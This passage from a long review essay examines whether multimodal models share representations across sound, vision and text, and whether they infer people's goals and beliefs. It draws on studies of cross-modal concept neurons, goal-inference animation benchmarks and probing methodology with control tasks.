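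These results are less contradictory than they look. A model writing a long description may need to return to the clip for each new detail, whereas a model choosing a letter makes only one decision. A nine-layer window centred on layer 31 also starts at layer 27, so some of the effect that Selvakumar's team found in deep layers could come from before layer 31. Either way, how much attention a model gives to a picture or a sound is a poor guide to what it uses.

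Suharitdamrong and colleagues also blocked direct attention between the audio and the video. The model's performance fell substantially on questions that depend on aligning the two, such as what a man says just before he puts on a jacket, but only slightly on questions that the picture alone could answer. The model therefore combines sight and sound when a question requires it, at least for speech.

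A model that combines sound and picture may still fail to notice when they conflict. In *Compositional Failure in Audio-Visual LLMs*, Sudheer, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a clip's sound matched its picture. Three versions of VideoLLaMA2-7B-AV scored near chance on the answers they gave in the required yes-or-no form. Training to align sound and picture more closely in time changed how often the model answered yes, but not how well it told matching clips from mismatched ones. If a model can't judge whether a cracking sound belongs to the nut on the screen, its responses to the sound and the picture are probably less closely connected than a shared unit would suggest.

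*Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) reports that when a text contradicts a soundtrack, audio language models tend to follow the text. Moving audio activations from late layers to earlier ones reduced this bias, which suggests that information about the sound sometimes becomes usable too late. For the nut unit, a caption with "to eat the nut" could therefore override the sound, so researchers need to test the sound without those words in the prompt.

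### Neurons shared by sound and text

Even if a model often fails to use a sound, it may represent the sound and its description with the same neurons. In *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for such neurons in three models that take in audio and text: Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio. The recordings covered 24 labels (nine animals, five emotions, two genders and eight spoken languages), which gives 72 combinations of model and label.

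For each label, the team gave a model recordings, such as angry voices, and separately gave it sentences, such as "The speaker feels angry." They then computed how distinctive each feed-forward neuron was for the label:

s(c) = μ(c) − average of μ(c′) over the other labels c′.

Here μ(c) is the neuron's average activation for label c. The subtraction removes activity that the neuron shows for every label. Lin and colleagues ranked the neurons by s, once for audio and once for text, and took the top k from each list, usually 100 or 200. They call the neurons on both lists cross-modal concept neurons.

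Earlier work had compared the whole activation vectors for sound and text by their cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. This can hide the overlap when neurons that are always active dominate the result. In an invented example with four neurons, two always have an activation of 10, the third has 1 only for dogs, and the fourth has 1 only for cats. A bark and the word "dog" then both give the vector (10, 10, 1, 0), while the word "cat" gives (10, 10, 0, 1). The bark has a similarity of 1 with "dog" but still 0.995 with "cat".

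Something similar happened in the real models. Whether the labels matched explained less than 10 percent of the variation in cosine similarity for animals, and less than 2 percent for the other attributes. It explained between 9 and 92 percent of the variation in overlap between lists of neurons, depending on the model and attribute. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the lists for an animal's sound and its description shared about 79 of 200 neurons on average, going by the overlap scores, where chance would give fewer than one. But the lists for one animal's sound and a different animal's description shared about 34, so many of the shared neurons aren't specific to one animal.

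Overlap could be incidental, so the team tested whether the neurons affect the model's answers. For steering, they computed the difference between a model's average activations for two labels using only the sentences, then added a multiple of it to the shared neurons while the model processed a recording of something else:

h̃ = h + λ(v_target − v_other).

Here h is the activation during the recording, each v is the average activation for one label's sentences, and λ sets the strength of the change. If sound and text share these neurons, a change computed from text should alter the model's output for a sound. In 42 of the 72 cases, it made the model output the target label significantly more often than the same kind of change to random sets of neurons did. In the most striking case, steering could make Qwen2.5-Omni output "happy" for every silent recording, compared with 20 percent of them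 without steering and 45 percent with the best random set.

Steering worked more often for some attributes and models than for others. Steering beat the random sets for 13 of the 15 emotion labels but only 12 of the 27 animal labels. It worked for 18 of 24 labels in Qwen2.5-Omni, 17 in Audio Flamingo 3 and 7 in DeSTA2.5-Audio.

The team also switched off growing numbers of shared neurons until accuracy fell by more than a tenth and stayed down. In Qwen2.5-Omni, emotion recognition began to decline after 1,618 neurons were switched off, about 0.3 percent of the total. The other three tasks did not decline until 71,812 were off. The target task declined before the others in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and attribute. One of these results, for gender in Audio Flamingo 3, appeared in only 39 percent of resamplings of the test data. The two exceptions were animals and languages in DeSTA2.5-Audio.

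Unlike the other models, DeSTA2.5-Audio receives a written transcript whenever it detects speech. A Korean transcript reveals the language without the audio, which may explain why the shared neurons matter less for recognizing language in this model. Transcripts can't explain the weak result for animals, because 94 percent of the animal recordings produced none. DeSTA2.5-Audio also has a different language model, which its developers left unchanged when they added audio. Lin and colleagues can't separate these factors with three models.

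In a test of emotions in Qwen2.5-Omni, the team replaced "angry" with "furious" and swapped the other emotion words for synonyms too. The method still picked out largely the same neurons, and switching them off did nearly as much damage, so the neurons don't just respond to a particular word. In a second test, the team intervened only at the positions that hold the sound. Steering the neurons and switching them off still worked, but less strongly, so part of the original effect probably came from how the model processed the question.

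This is good evidence that the same neurons help a model recognise an attribute in sound and in text. But none of the labels is a purpose, and hardly any describes an action. The animal labels come closest to describing one, because the recordings contain animal sounds and one of the five sentences for each animal names its sound, such as "a dog barking". Dogs and barking always appear together in this set, so the experiment can't show whether a neuron represents the animal, the noise or the act.

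### Voices and faces

Lin and colleagues used recordings without pictures. In *Emotion Across Speech and Faces*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared sound with vision in Gemma-4-12B, MiniCPM-o-4.5 and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. They looked for neurons that fire more often for one emotion than for any other, once with recorded voices and once with photographs of faces. The recordings and photographs came from separate datasets, so the voices were not matched to particular faces.

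In Gemma, switching off the face neurons for an emotion reduced recognition of that emotion in faces from 60 to 35 percent on average, while recognition of other emotions rose slightly. Face neurons and voice neurons overlapped little, but they overlapped more when the emotions matched. Neurons found with voices also affected recognition of the same emotion in faces, and vice versa. This is closer than Lin and colleagues' experiment to the evidence that would be needed for the nut unit, because it connects sight with sound and tests the connection by intervention.

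The evidence has gaps. The models were poor at recognising emotions in voices, scoring between 27 and 37 percent where guessing would give 20. Both tasks also offered the same five emotions as answers, so the shared neurons may help the model choose between the words "anger" and "fear" after separate neurons have processed the face and the voice. A neuron that responds to both shouting and scowling could also just be responding to two familiar cues for anger, as Goh and colleagues said of CLIP's emotion neurons.

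### Does one concept have one direction?

Researchers also look for shared content beyond individual neurons, using sparse autoencoders to test whether a concept has the same direction in a model's activations for every modality. So far, this work has mostly covered images and text.

Lee and colleagues found that the image and text directions for the same concept often differ in CLIP-type models. For baseball, the two had a cosine similarity of 0.58, or an angle of about 55 degrees.

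This creates a trade-off for anyone who wants a single multimodal feature. If an SAE represents the image and text directions by one direction halfway between them, it loses a share (1 − ρ)/2 of each one's squared length, where ρ is their cosine similarity. For baseball, ρ is 0.58, so the loss is 21 percent. An SAE with enough features can avoid this loss by using separate features for images and text, which is why standard training favours separate features.

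Researchers can also force features to be shared. Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025) did this in *SPARC*, a method that trains one set of features on CLIP's image vectors, its text vectors and the vectors of DINO, a model trained only on images. SPARC adds up each feature's scores across the three sets of vectors and keeps the same top features for all of them. On a measure of whether a feature has the same meaning in each set, it reached 0.80 out of 1, compared with 0.22 for an earlier method. SPARC is useful for comparing models, but it imposes much of this agreement. Each set of vectors also has its own decoder, so a shared feature can still stand for a different direction in each set.

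Liao and colleagues used a gentler constraint, a training penalty that ties features to image regions. At one layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the penalty increased the share of features with consistent explanations for images and text by 4.3 percent. Features were also much less coherent for images than for text. In the middle of the model, an ordinary sparse autoencoder scored 0.49 for images and 0.87 for text on Pach and colleagues' similarity measure.

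The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns that features in different modalities can share a label but differ in direction or causal role. So labeling both an image feature and an audio feature "nut-cracking" doesn't show that the model treats them as the same thing. Lin and colleagues' steering experiment is stronger evidence, because a change computed from text altered the answers about sound.

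### From shared content to goals

Suppose the nut unit passed all of these tests: it responded to the crack even when the picture showed a bird, changing it using a direction computed from text altered the model's description of the sound, and switching it off impaired recognition of nut-cracking more than recognition of other actions. We could then reasonably say that the unit represents the same content in sight, sound and text. But that content could be just the event of a nut breaking, without the person's reason for breaking it.

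Lin and colleagues' method would have difficulty finding neurons for purposes. A recording of a dog is enough to identify the label "dog" in their experiment, but you can't tell from the crack of a nut whether the woman wants to eat it or test the nutcracker. If the recordings for the two purposes were identical, every neuron would have the same average activation for both, so every distinctiveness score for audio would be zero and the method would find no neurons. It could find some only if the recordings differed, for instance if plates clinked in one set and machines hummed in the other. But then it would pick out neurons for plates and machines along with any neurons for purposes.

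The later checks wouldn't remove these neurons. The text "She wants to eat the nut" may well activate a neuron for dining sounds, because people write about eating and plates together. A paraphrase that uses "have a snack" would probably activate it too. Steering the neuron could make the model report that the woman is about to eat, and switching it off could make the model worse at telling eating from testing. These results would show that the model uses the neuron to judge her purpose, but the neuron could still encode only dining sounds, which are a clue to that purpose.

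Sound is more informative about the immediate goal of opening the nut, because a crack usually means that the shell has broken. But a walnut makes much the same crack when someone accidentally steps on it. A unit that responds to both the crack and the word "opened" could therefore be encoding the outcome, whether or not anyone intended it.

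## Can models infer a goal when the familiar cues are removed or misleading?

In ordinary videos, cues such as the nutcracker and the dinner table suggest what someone is doing and why. To test how much a model depends on such cues, researchers remove one or arrange the scene so that the cue points to the wrong answer, then check whether the model still gets the action or goal right.

A test like this can rule out simple explanations for a correct answer. If a model still answers "cracking" after the walnut has disappeared from the video, it can't be relying only on seeing the walnut. A wrong answer is less informative, because the model may contain the right information without using it, as Qwen2.5-Omni did with many sounds.

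Tests of this kind can't identify a unit that represents a goal, though, because each answer depends on many units at once. A model might answer correctly by combining the direction of a reach with the last object touched, even if none of its units represents a goal. A unit might also track the goal without the rest of the model using it. Many of the models in these tests, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, are also closed, so outside researchers can read their answers but can't measure their units.

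### Removing the hands or the object

In *Do Egocentric Video-Language Models Capture Both Hand- and Object-Centric Cues?*, Tateno, Stergiou and colleagues (2026) took 2,652 egocentric clips of people cooking, which show roughly what the cook sees. They made two versions of each clip, erasing the hands from one and the handled object from the other, and used software to fill in the gaps. For nut-cracking, one version would show a nut breaking with no hand near it, and the other a hand squeezing an empty nutcracker. The model was given the object's name and had to pick the right verb from 97, so random guessing would be correct about 1 percent of the time.

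Eighteen people took an easier version of the test, with 96 clips and ten verbs to choose from. They were right 73.6 percent of the time on the original clips, 70.5 percent when they could see only the object, and 63.9 percent when they could see only the hands. Hands alone were often enough for stirring and washing, which have distinctive movements, but much less often for taking something or putting it down. In 24 percent of the hands-only trials, people said they had relied on an object, such as a tool moving nearby, so the object cues had not been completely removed.

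The table gives the models' accuracy in percent on the 97-verb test.

| Model | Original clip | Hands only | Object only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaViLa | 18.5 | 12.7 | 10.3 |
| Helping Hands | 23.8 | 15.7 | 14.2 |
| EgoVideo | 22.9 | 14.1 | 16.4 |
| VideoChat2 | 21.6 | 15.2 | 19.2 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 26.9 | 21.0 | 24.3 |
| New model by Tateno and colleagues | 26.9 | 19.2 | 19.5 |

LaViLa and Helping Hands, which learned only from egocentric video, did worse without the hands than without the object. EgoVideo, VideoChat2 and LLaVA-Video-7B, which learned from more varied video, did worse without the object. LLaVA-Video-7B lost only 2.6 points when the hands were removed. The new model learned from the same egocentric videos as LaViLa, but its training often hid the hands or the object and made it reconstruct the missing part. It relied on the hands and the object about equally.

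On the ten-verb test, LaViLa, Helping Hands and the new model scored between 52 and 56 percent with the original clips, but only 34 to 45 percent with clips that showed just the object. People scored 70.5 percent on those object-only clips. The test used only 96 clips, so small differences mean little, but the gap between people and the models is large.

Editing a video can leave traces that confuse a model. To test for this, the team erased and refilled part of the background instead, which lowered the new model's accuracy by less than a point. The larger drops therefore come mostly from the missing hands and objects.

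The kitchen and the object's name also remained as cues in every clip. A model given the word "walnut" could guess "crack" with little visual evidence. The ten-verb test makes such guesses harder because its wrong options are the verbs that most often accompany the object in the dataset's training clips. The 97-verb test lacks this safeguard, and Helping Hands sometimes gave answers such as "bake" that fitted the kitchen better than the action.

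A model that relies on the object may be tracking how the object changes, which is useful for inferring a goal such as an opened nut, or it may be recognising the object and picking a verb that goes with it. A second test in the same paper gave models pictures of an object before and after a change and required them to choose the right description of the change from five. LaViLa scored 24.7 percent, Helping Hands 26.5 and the new model 30.0, where guessing would give 20. These models barely recognise the change that a unit for "opened nut" would have to track. The test didn't include the varied-video models, so it can't show which explanation fits them.

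Even a perfect score on verbs would leave the purpose open, because "crack" is also the right answer for the factory worker.

### The old object or the old place

In 1998, the psychologist Amanda Woodward published an experiment that separates an action's target from its movement. Infants repeatedly watched a hand reach for one of two toys. The experimenter then swapped the toys, and the hand either repeated its earlier movement, reaching the other toy, or made a new movement to reach the same toy. The infants looked longer when the hand reached for the other toy, which suggests that they expected it to pursue the same toy as before. They did not show this pattern when an inanimate object replaced the hand.

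In 2005, Luo and Baillargeon showed five-month-olds a box that started moving by itself. The infants expected the box to pursue the object it had approached earlier. They had probably never seen a box do this, so a learned association between hands and toys can't easily explain the result.

In 2021, Gandhi and colleagues introduced the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, which adapted infant experiments about agents and their goals to test AI. In a 2023 study, infants expected agents to go for objects rather than places, while the AI models often predicted the place. Other teams later built neural networks and Bayesian models to solve the benchmark. These results are now mainly of historical interest because they concern specialised systems rather than today's general-purpose VLMs.

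A newer comparison, *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (Treger and Ullman, 2025), tests general-purpose models directly with simple icon animations. In half of them, an animate actor such as a girl or a dog moved to one of two objects. The objects then swapped places, and the viewer chose which of two pictures was more likely to come next, one with the actor at the original object or one with the actor at the original place. In the other half, a pendulum pushed an inanimate thing such as a ball towards one of the objects. The correct answer was the original object for animate actors and the original place for inanimate things.

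Two hundred adults each watched one animation, and eight VLMs received up to ten frames from every animation. Treger and Ullman report accuracy, but the table below shows how often people and models chose the old object, which makes it easier to see whether they treated the two kinds of actor differently. Guessing would give about 50 percent in both columns.

| | Animate actor: chose the old object (%) | Inanimate actor: chose the old object (%) |
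|---|---|---|
| People | 75 | 19 |
| GPT-4o | 35 | 40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 42 |
| Qwen VL Max | 48 | 51 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41 | 53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 | 6 |

GPT-4o, Qwen VL Max, Gemini 3.1 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made much the same choices whether the actor was a girl or a ball. Newer or larger models from the same companies have done better. GPT-5.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus scored slightly higher than people when the actor was animate, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

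Claude Opus 4.6 distinguished animate from inanimate actors, choosing the old object about six times as often for animate ones. But it was strongly biased towards the old place and was right about animate actors only 37 percent of the time.

When asked, the eight models distinguished animate actors from inanimate ones with an average accuracy of 98 percent. Treger and Ullman conclude that the models with low scores recognise that an actor is animate but don't use this to predict what it will do. This conclusion fits GPT-4o well but seems too strong for Claude Opus 4.6.

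High scores don't show that a model represents a goal either. The pendulum appears only with inanimate actors, so a model could use it to tell the two conditions apart. A model could also get the animate actors right by associating the girl with the cake within a single clip and predicting that she will appear next to it again. One test would be to show someone pushing the girl's chair to the cake, which would keep the association but give much less reason to think she wants cake. Current models' training data probably also includes descriptions of Woodward's experiment.

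A training experiment in the paper bears on whether a network learns the idea of a goal-directed actor by itself. Two networks learned to predict where an actor would go next. Both received the same lists of what each frame contained, but one network's lists also labelled the actor as animate or inanimate. The labels had no built-in meaning, so the network had to learn what they implied.

With 320 training sequences, the network with labels reached perfect accuracy, while the one without labels levelled off at about 80 percent. Four times as much data raised the latter to only 87 percent. In a harder version, after further training on entirely new actors, it reached 65 percent, compared with 100 percent for the network with labels. The network without labels could in principle have learned that actors come in two kinds, but it seems to have learned mostly about particular actors. The training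 sets were tiny by VLM standards, and the label supplied exactly the variable that the task depends on. Still, the experiment illustrates that a network can fail to discover a category that would be very useful for prediction.

### Triangles that chase and persuade

Abstract shapes have far fewer associations than hands, cakes or kitchens. In 1944, Heider and Simmel found that adults who watched a film of moving geometric shapes described them as characters with aims. Psychologists now often use the Frith-Happé animations, which are silent clips of two triangles that last about 20 seconds. In some clips the triangles drift at random, in others one chases or follows the other, and in a third kind one persuades, mocks or deceives the other.

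In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had nine VLMs describe twelve of these clips in their own words. Three language models scored each description from 0 to 5 for how much it attributed intentions to the triangles, and from 0 to 3 for how well it fitted the clip. On the persuading and mocking clips, the VLMs averaged 2.31 for intention, compared with a published average of 4.3 for typical adults. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest at 3.08, and Grok 4.3 lowest at 1.00.

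Free descriptions have no chance level, but the VLMs' average score of 0.92 on the clips of drifting triangles gives a rough baseline. They averaged 1.97 on the chasing clips, and the two scores together were fairly close to those of adults. The models were better at describing an immediate goal, such as catching the other triangle, than a further aim, such as coaxing it out of a box.

Two control tests make even the better results less impressive. In the first, four of the VLMs described the clips again with the frames in reverse order, without being told. Their average intention score on the persuading and mocking clips fell only from 2.65 to 2.56. In the second, they saw just one frame from the middle of each clip and still scored 1.96. Reversing a chase should change who seems to be chasing whom, yet the scores for how well descriptions fitted the chasing clips fell only from 1.83 to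 1.67. The models may be inferring a story from the triangles' positions and the box around them, or from a general pattern of movement that looks similar forwards and backwards. Each model was run only once on these tests, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Motion across several frames did seem to help the models recognise when nothing purposeful was happening. They attributed more intention to the drifting triangles when shown a single frame (1.48) than when shown the full set (0.98).

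Some of the models' difficulty may lie in following the motion, which they had to work out from a grid of 16 stills per clip. When the stills were numbered, five of the nine models attributed the most intention to the persuading and mocking clips, less to the chases and the least to random drifting. None did when the numbers were missing. Gemini 2.5 Pro can take in video directly, and in a check using only three clips, its descriptions based on the grid scored similarly to those based on the video.

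The comparison with people is also rough because human raters scored the adults' descriptions, while language models scored the VLMs' descriptions. The language models reproduced the expected scores for 14 published examples, but no human raters scored the VLMs' descriptions.

### Two agents and one ball

Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, used animations in which the right answer is known. Their dataset, PHASE, contains 500 clips of two simulated agents moving among walls, balls and four coloured squares. Each agent has one of 36 goals, such as getting the blue ball to the yellow square or keeping the other agent away from it. Agents differ in size and strength, so one may need help to move a ball. Twenty people watched each of 100 test clips and chose a goal for each agent. They chose correctly 78 percent of the time, while guessing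 would give about 3 percent. They also judged correctly whether the agents were friendly, neutral or adversarial 89 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by guessing.

The team built a model called SIMPLE that uses inverse planning together with a simulation of physics. It starts from a hypothesis h about both agents' goals, their relationship and their strength. It then simulates how agents like that would move and compares the result with the clip:

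P(h | s) ∝ exp(−β Σₜ ‖sₜ − ŝₜ‖) × P(h).

Here sₜ is the observed position of everything at time t, ŝₜ is the simulated position, and P(h) is the prior. The constant β determines how quickly a hypothesis loses probability as its simulation departs from the clip. SIMPLE works with 15 hypotheses at a time and revises them over six rounds, focusing mostly on the moments where the simulation fits worst.

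Ying and colleagues compared SIMPLE with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a version of inverse planning that lacks physics, and SocialGNN, a neural network trained on PHASE clips. SIMPLE was the most accurate overall. Its probabilities for the agents' goals had a correlation of 0.82 with people's choices, compared with less than 0.6 for each of the other three models.

The clearest difference came from clips where two agents pull the same ball towards different squares. The agents and the ball move together, which usually happens when agents cooperate. SocialGNN classified none of these relationships correctly and often mistook the agents' goals for shared ones. SIMPLE got 91 percent of the relationships right, because agents with a shared goal wouldn't produce such jerky movement. It was less accurate at naming the exact goals, at 59 percent compared with 76 percent for people.

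When the agents had unrelated goals, inverse planning without physics was good at recognising that their relationship was neutral, but it identified the right goals only 35 percent of the time. It records whether an agent touches a ball or stands near a square, but not whether the agent is strong enough to push the ball to the square.

This is good evidence that simulating agents can reveal their goals and avoid an error made by a system that relies on familiar movements. It is much weaker evidence about what VLMs can't do. SIMPLE is given the exact positions of everything in the clip and contains the same kind of simulator that produced the animations. Gemini had to extract the positions from video first, so its lower scores may partly reflect poor vision. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also older than the Gemini models in the triangle and Woodward-type tests, and newer models might do better.

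The last frame of a PHASE clip can also reveal the goal, for example when the clip ends after an agent delivers the blue ball to the yellow square. The tug-of-war clips are more informative because at least one agent fails to achieve its goal. All 36 goals in PHASE are immediate outcomes, so it can't test whether a model infers why an agent wants the ball on the yellow square.

### What people want and what they can see

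VLMs appeared much better at judging intentions on an earlier benchmark. *Vision Language Models See What You Want but Not What You See* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested 37 models on IntentBench, a set of 100 questions about single images, many of which show ambiguous everyday situations. All the models did better than chance (about 25 percent), and GPT-4o came close to human accuracy. Larger models tended to do better, although size explained only 28 percent of the variation in scores.

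The same models failed PerspectBench, a test of visual perspective in which a doll looks at a group of cans from one side and the model has to work out how the cans look from there. None of the models scored above chance, which was about 29 percent. Scores were significantly below chance, so most of the errors were probably not random. This would happen if the models often chose the view from the camera. Scores on the two benchmarks were unrelated, with a correlation of 0.03.

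Gao and colleagues recognise that a model might answer the intention questions by association, and that pictures similar to those in IntentBench may be common in the training data. They rewrote any question that fewer than 80 percent of participants answered correctly. This makes the questions fair, but it probably also favours scenes where ordinary cues point to the right answer, which may make them easier to answer by association.

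GPT-4o's results elsewhere support this objection. The model came close to people on IntentBench, but in the Woodward-type test it chose the old object for only 35 percent of animate actors, which is below chance. The tests differ in more than their cues, since one uses single pictures and the other a sequence of frames. Even so, a model that had learned to infer goals in general should have done better on such a simple animation. Even high IntentBench scores are therefore weak evidence that a model infers goals.

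The failure on visual perspective matters for cases like the unseen bowl of shelled nuts, where the right inference depends on what the woman can see. Zhang and colleagues tested their nine VLMs on a similar problem, using pictures of coloured blocks on a table. A "director" on the far side asks for the largest block to be moved, but a screen hides that block from the director, who must therefore mean the largest one the director can see.

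The models correctly identified which blocks the director could see in 71 percent of cases, but they chose the right block to move in only 12 percent and the one hidden from the director in 78 percent. When the team removed the screen, the seven models they retested made no mistakes, so the models had understood the instruction and could compare the blocks.

One model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, chose the right block in all twelve scenes. Gao and colleagues had suggested that VLMs might need a different architecture to acquire this kind of reasoning. Gemini's result makes that less plausible but doesn't refute it, because working out which blocks someone can see is easier than working out how a scene looks from the other side.

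Several other models improved when, before choosing a block, they had to state which blocks the director could see. Average accuracy rose from 12 to 59 percent, and Gemini 3.5 Flash went from none of the twelve scenes to all of them. Such models can work out what the director sees but don't use that information unless the prompt calls for it. GPT-5.4 still got none right. It might well treat the shelled nuts behind the woman as a reason to doubt that she is hungry.

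## What does it prove when a goal or belief can be read out of a model's activations?

Researchers use probes to look for a goal inside a model instead of in its answers. To build a linear probe for the nut example, a researcher collects clips of people cracking walnuts and labels each clip 1 if the person wants to eat and 0 if the person is testing the tool. The researcher runs the clips through the model and records the activation vector x at one place, such as a single attention head. The probe computes

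p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ·x + b)),

where p is its estimate of the probability that the label is 1. Training adjusts the weights θ and the constant b so that p is high for clips labelled 1 and low for the others, while the model itself stays the same. If the probe also works on new clips, the two groups of activations lie mostly on opposite sides of a flat boundary, and θ is the direction that leads from one side to the other.

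A probe that predicts a person's purpose from a model's activations may be relying on a cue such as a dinner table, and the model may never use the information the probe decodes. A probe can also learn the task itself from its training labels, even if the model doesn't represent that purpose.

### Memorised labels, correlated cues and unused information

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can learn by itself. Their probes read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. A probe could do this by recognising each word and memorising its usual label. Hewitt and Liang therefore trained the same kind of probe on a control task, in which each distinct word had a random label that stayed the same in every sentence. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control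 task.

A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the network could have memorised nearly everything. In the nut example, a probe might memorise which people in the clips are eaters. The matching control would give each person a random label.

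Control tasks can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5 percent on random labels, although another test suggested that the probe learned little by itself. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't help a probe predict random labels. Each label depends only on the word, and a model's activations usually contain information about which word it is.

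A random-features baseline tests how much the model's training contributed to a probe's performance. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights. That copy still preserves much of its input in scrambled form, so the probe can do surprisingly well. Only the difference in the probe's performance between the trained and random networks is evidence of something the model learned. Hewitt and Liang regard such baselines as a complement to control tasks.

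Neither remedy deals fully with correlated cues. The random-features baseline can expose a cue that is obvious in the pixels, such as a brighter room, but not one that only a trained network recognises, such as a dinner table. Random labels don't expose the table either, because they break the label's link with the table as well as with the purpose. A probe that detects tables would do well on the real labels and badly on the random ones, just like a probe that detects purposes, so both would have high selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability research, therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

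A better control holds the suspected cue constant. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Early activations succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. The probes trained on real labels still scored higher than the control probes, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the nut probe, the same control would shuffle "eat" and "test" among the clips with a dinner table, and separately among those without one. This method works only for cues that the researcher has thought of.

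Researchers have to intervene on a model's activations to find out whether it uses the information, and the result can depend on what they ask the model afterwards. *CARD* (Majumdar, Kögel and Bulling, 2026) tested four open VLMs on animations in which two agents hold levers that open gates for a third. Probes for whether an agent had seen the relevant event were 78 to 94 percent accurate. Steering along the probes' directions shifted the results on questions about what the agent had seen by 15 points in Qwen2-VL and 33 in Gemma-4, but on questions about what the agent should do next, the shifts were 0 and 5 points. The models kept giving the same cautious answer, such as "don't release" the lever. A model can therefore use information about an agent's view for one question and make little or no use of it for another where it matters just as much.

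Majumdar and colleagues also ran a control with random labels, on which the probes' accuracy fell to chance. They conclude that spurious correlations can't explain the accuracy on the real labels. The control makes memorising unlikely, but a probe that read a cue correlated with the real labels would also have fallen to chance on random ones.

Switching off the direction a probe has found is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the model's answers don't change, the same information may still be available along other directions. The title of *Refit the Probe* (2026) suggests training a new probe after the ablation to see whether it can still read the property.

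### Failed actions

People in videos usually succeed at what they are doing, so a probe for the goal could be detecting only the outcome. Epstein, Chen and Vondrick (2019), in *Oops! Predicting Unintentional Action in Video*, collected 20,338 clips from YouTube "fail" compilations, in which people trip, spill things or miss a jump. Three workers marked the moment in each labelled clip when the action stopped being intentional, and they agreed closely, with a median standard deviation of about half a second.

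The team then trained linear classifiers to sort one-second stretches of video into intentional, unintentional and the transition between them. The classifier was right 53.6 percent of the time with features from a network trained on more than 600,000 labelled action videos, and 48.2 percent of the time with features from a network that apparently had random weights. Guessing would give 33.3 percent. Training the network therefore accounted for only about 5 of the 20 points above chance. A separate classifier given only the amount of motion reached 44.0 percent. Much of the difference between accidents and intended actions in these clips seems to be how suddenly things move.

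Editing left another cue, because the failure often fell near the middle of the clip. Always guessing the middle located the failure to within a second 53.1 percent of the time, which was better than several of the networks but far below the 88 percent agreement among people.

Epstein and Vondrick (2020), in *Learning Goals from Failure*, argue that a model can't learn to tell goals from actions unless it sees failures. If everyone who swings at a ball hits it, "swinging at a ball" and "trying to hit a ball" describe the same videos. This is a good argument for including failures, but other examples can help too. The factory worker succeeds in cracking the walnut, and his case still separates the action from its usual purpose. Failures also have familiar cues of their own, as the motion result shows.

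To test the idea, Epstein and Vondrick trained a network to detect when actions in the Oops! videos become unintentional and whether clips are in the right order. They asked workers "What was the goal in this video?" and "What went wrong?", and reduced each answer to a subject, a verb and an object, such as "athlete wins game". They then froze the network and trained a linear layer on its features to predict these words. The table shows the percentage of top predictions that were right.

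| Features | Subject | Verb | Object | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.7 | 22.7 | 44.8 | 1.4 |
| Trained on labelled, mostly successful actions | 26.8 | 27.3 | 36.0 | 2.1 |
| Trained on failures, short clips only | 29.4 | 26.4 | 44.7 | 2.9 |
| Epstein and Vondrick's network | 34.3 | 29.7 | 45.0 | 3.3 |

For objects, random features did as well as the new network and clearly better than features trained on successful actions. Guessing uniformly from the whole vocabulary would almost never be right, so the linear layer probably learned which words are common. Without the comparison to random features, the new network's 45 percent accuracy on objects would look like strong evidence that it represents what people are acting on. The new network beat random features by 7 points on verbs, the part of the description closest to the goal, but it got the whole description right only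 3.3 percent of the time.

The scores also mix goals with failures, because once something goes wrong in a video, the correct description is the failure rather than the goal. The table therefore doesn't show whether the goal can still be read while the action is failing, which is what matters in the example of the child with the walnut in the door hinge.

A further experiment by Epstein and Vondrick comes closer to this. They adjusted the features of the failed part of a video until the network classified it as intentional, while keeping it consistent with the start of the video. The original goal then appeared among the top five predictions 1.6 percentage points more often, and the failure 3.3 points less often. The effect is small, and the goal may have come from the start of the video, where the person was still succeeding.

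They also looked for single neurons whose activity correlates with words in the descriptions, and report that some seem to respond to a shared intention across different actions and scenes. These neurons closely resemble the nut unit. But the evidence they show is the five clips that most activated each of the three best neurons, and a neuron's strongest responses can be misleading, as they were for the Donald Trump neuron in CLIP.

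### What the yellow triangle believes

Inferring a person's goal can depend on what they believe, as with the shelled nuts behind the woman. In *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) probed two 7-billion-parameter VLMs, LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL, for beliefs. Their dataset, GridToM, has 1,296 pairs of an animation and a written description. In a typical story, a white triangle enters a red room and shuts the door while a yellow triangle watches. Yellow goes into a green room, and white then moves to a purple one. If yellow leaves its door open, it sees the move and correctly believes that white is in the purple room. If it shuts the door, it falsely believes that white is still in the red room.

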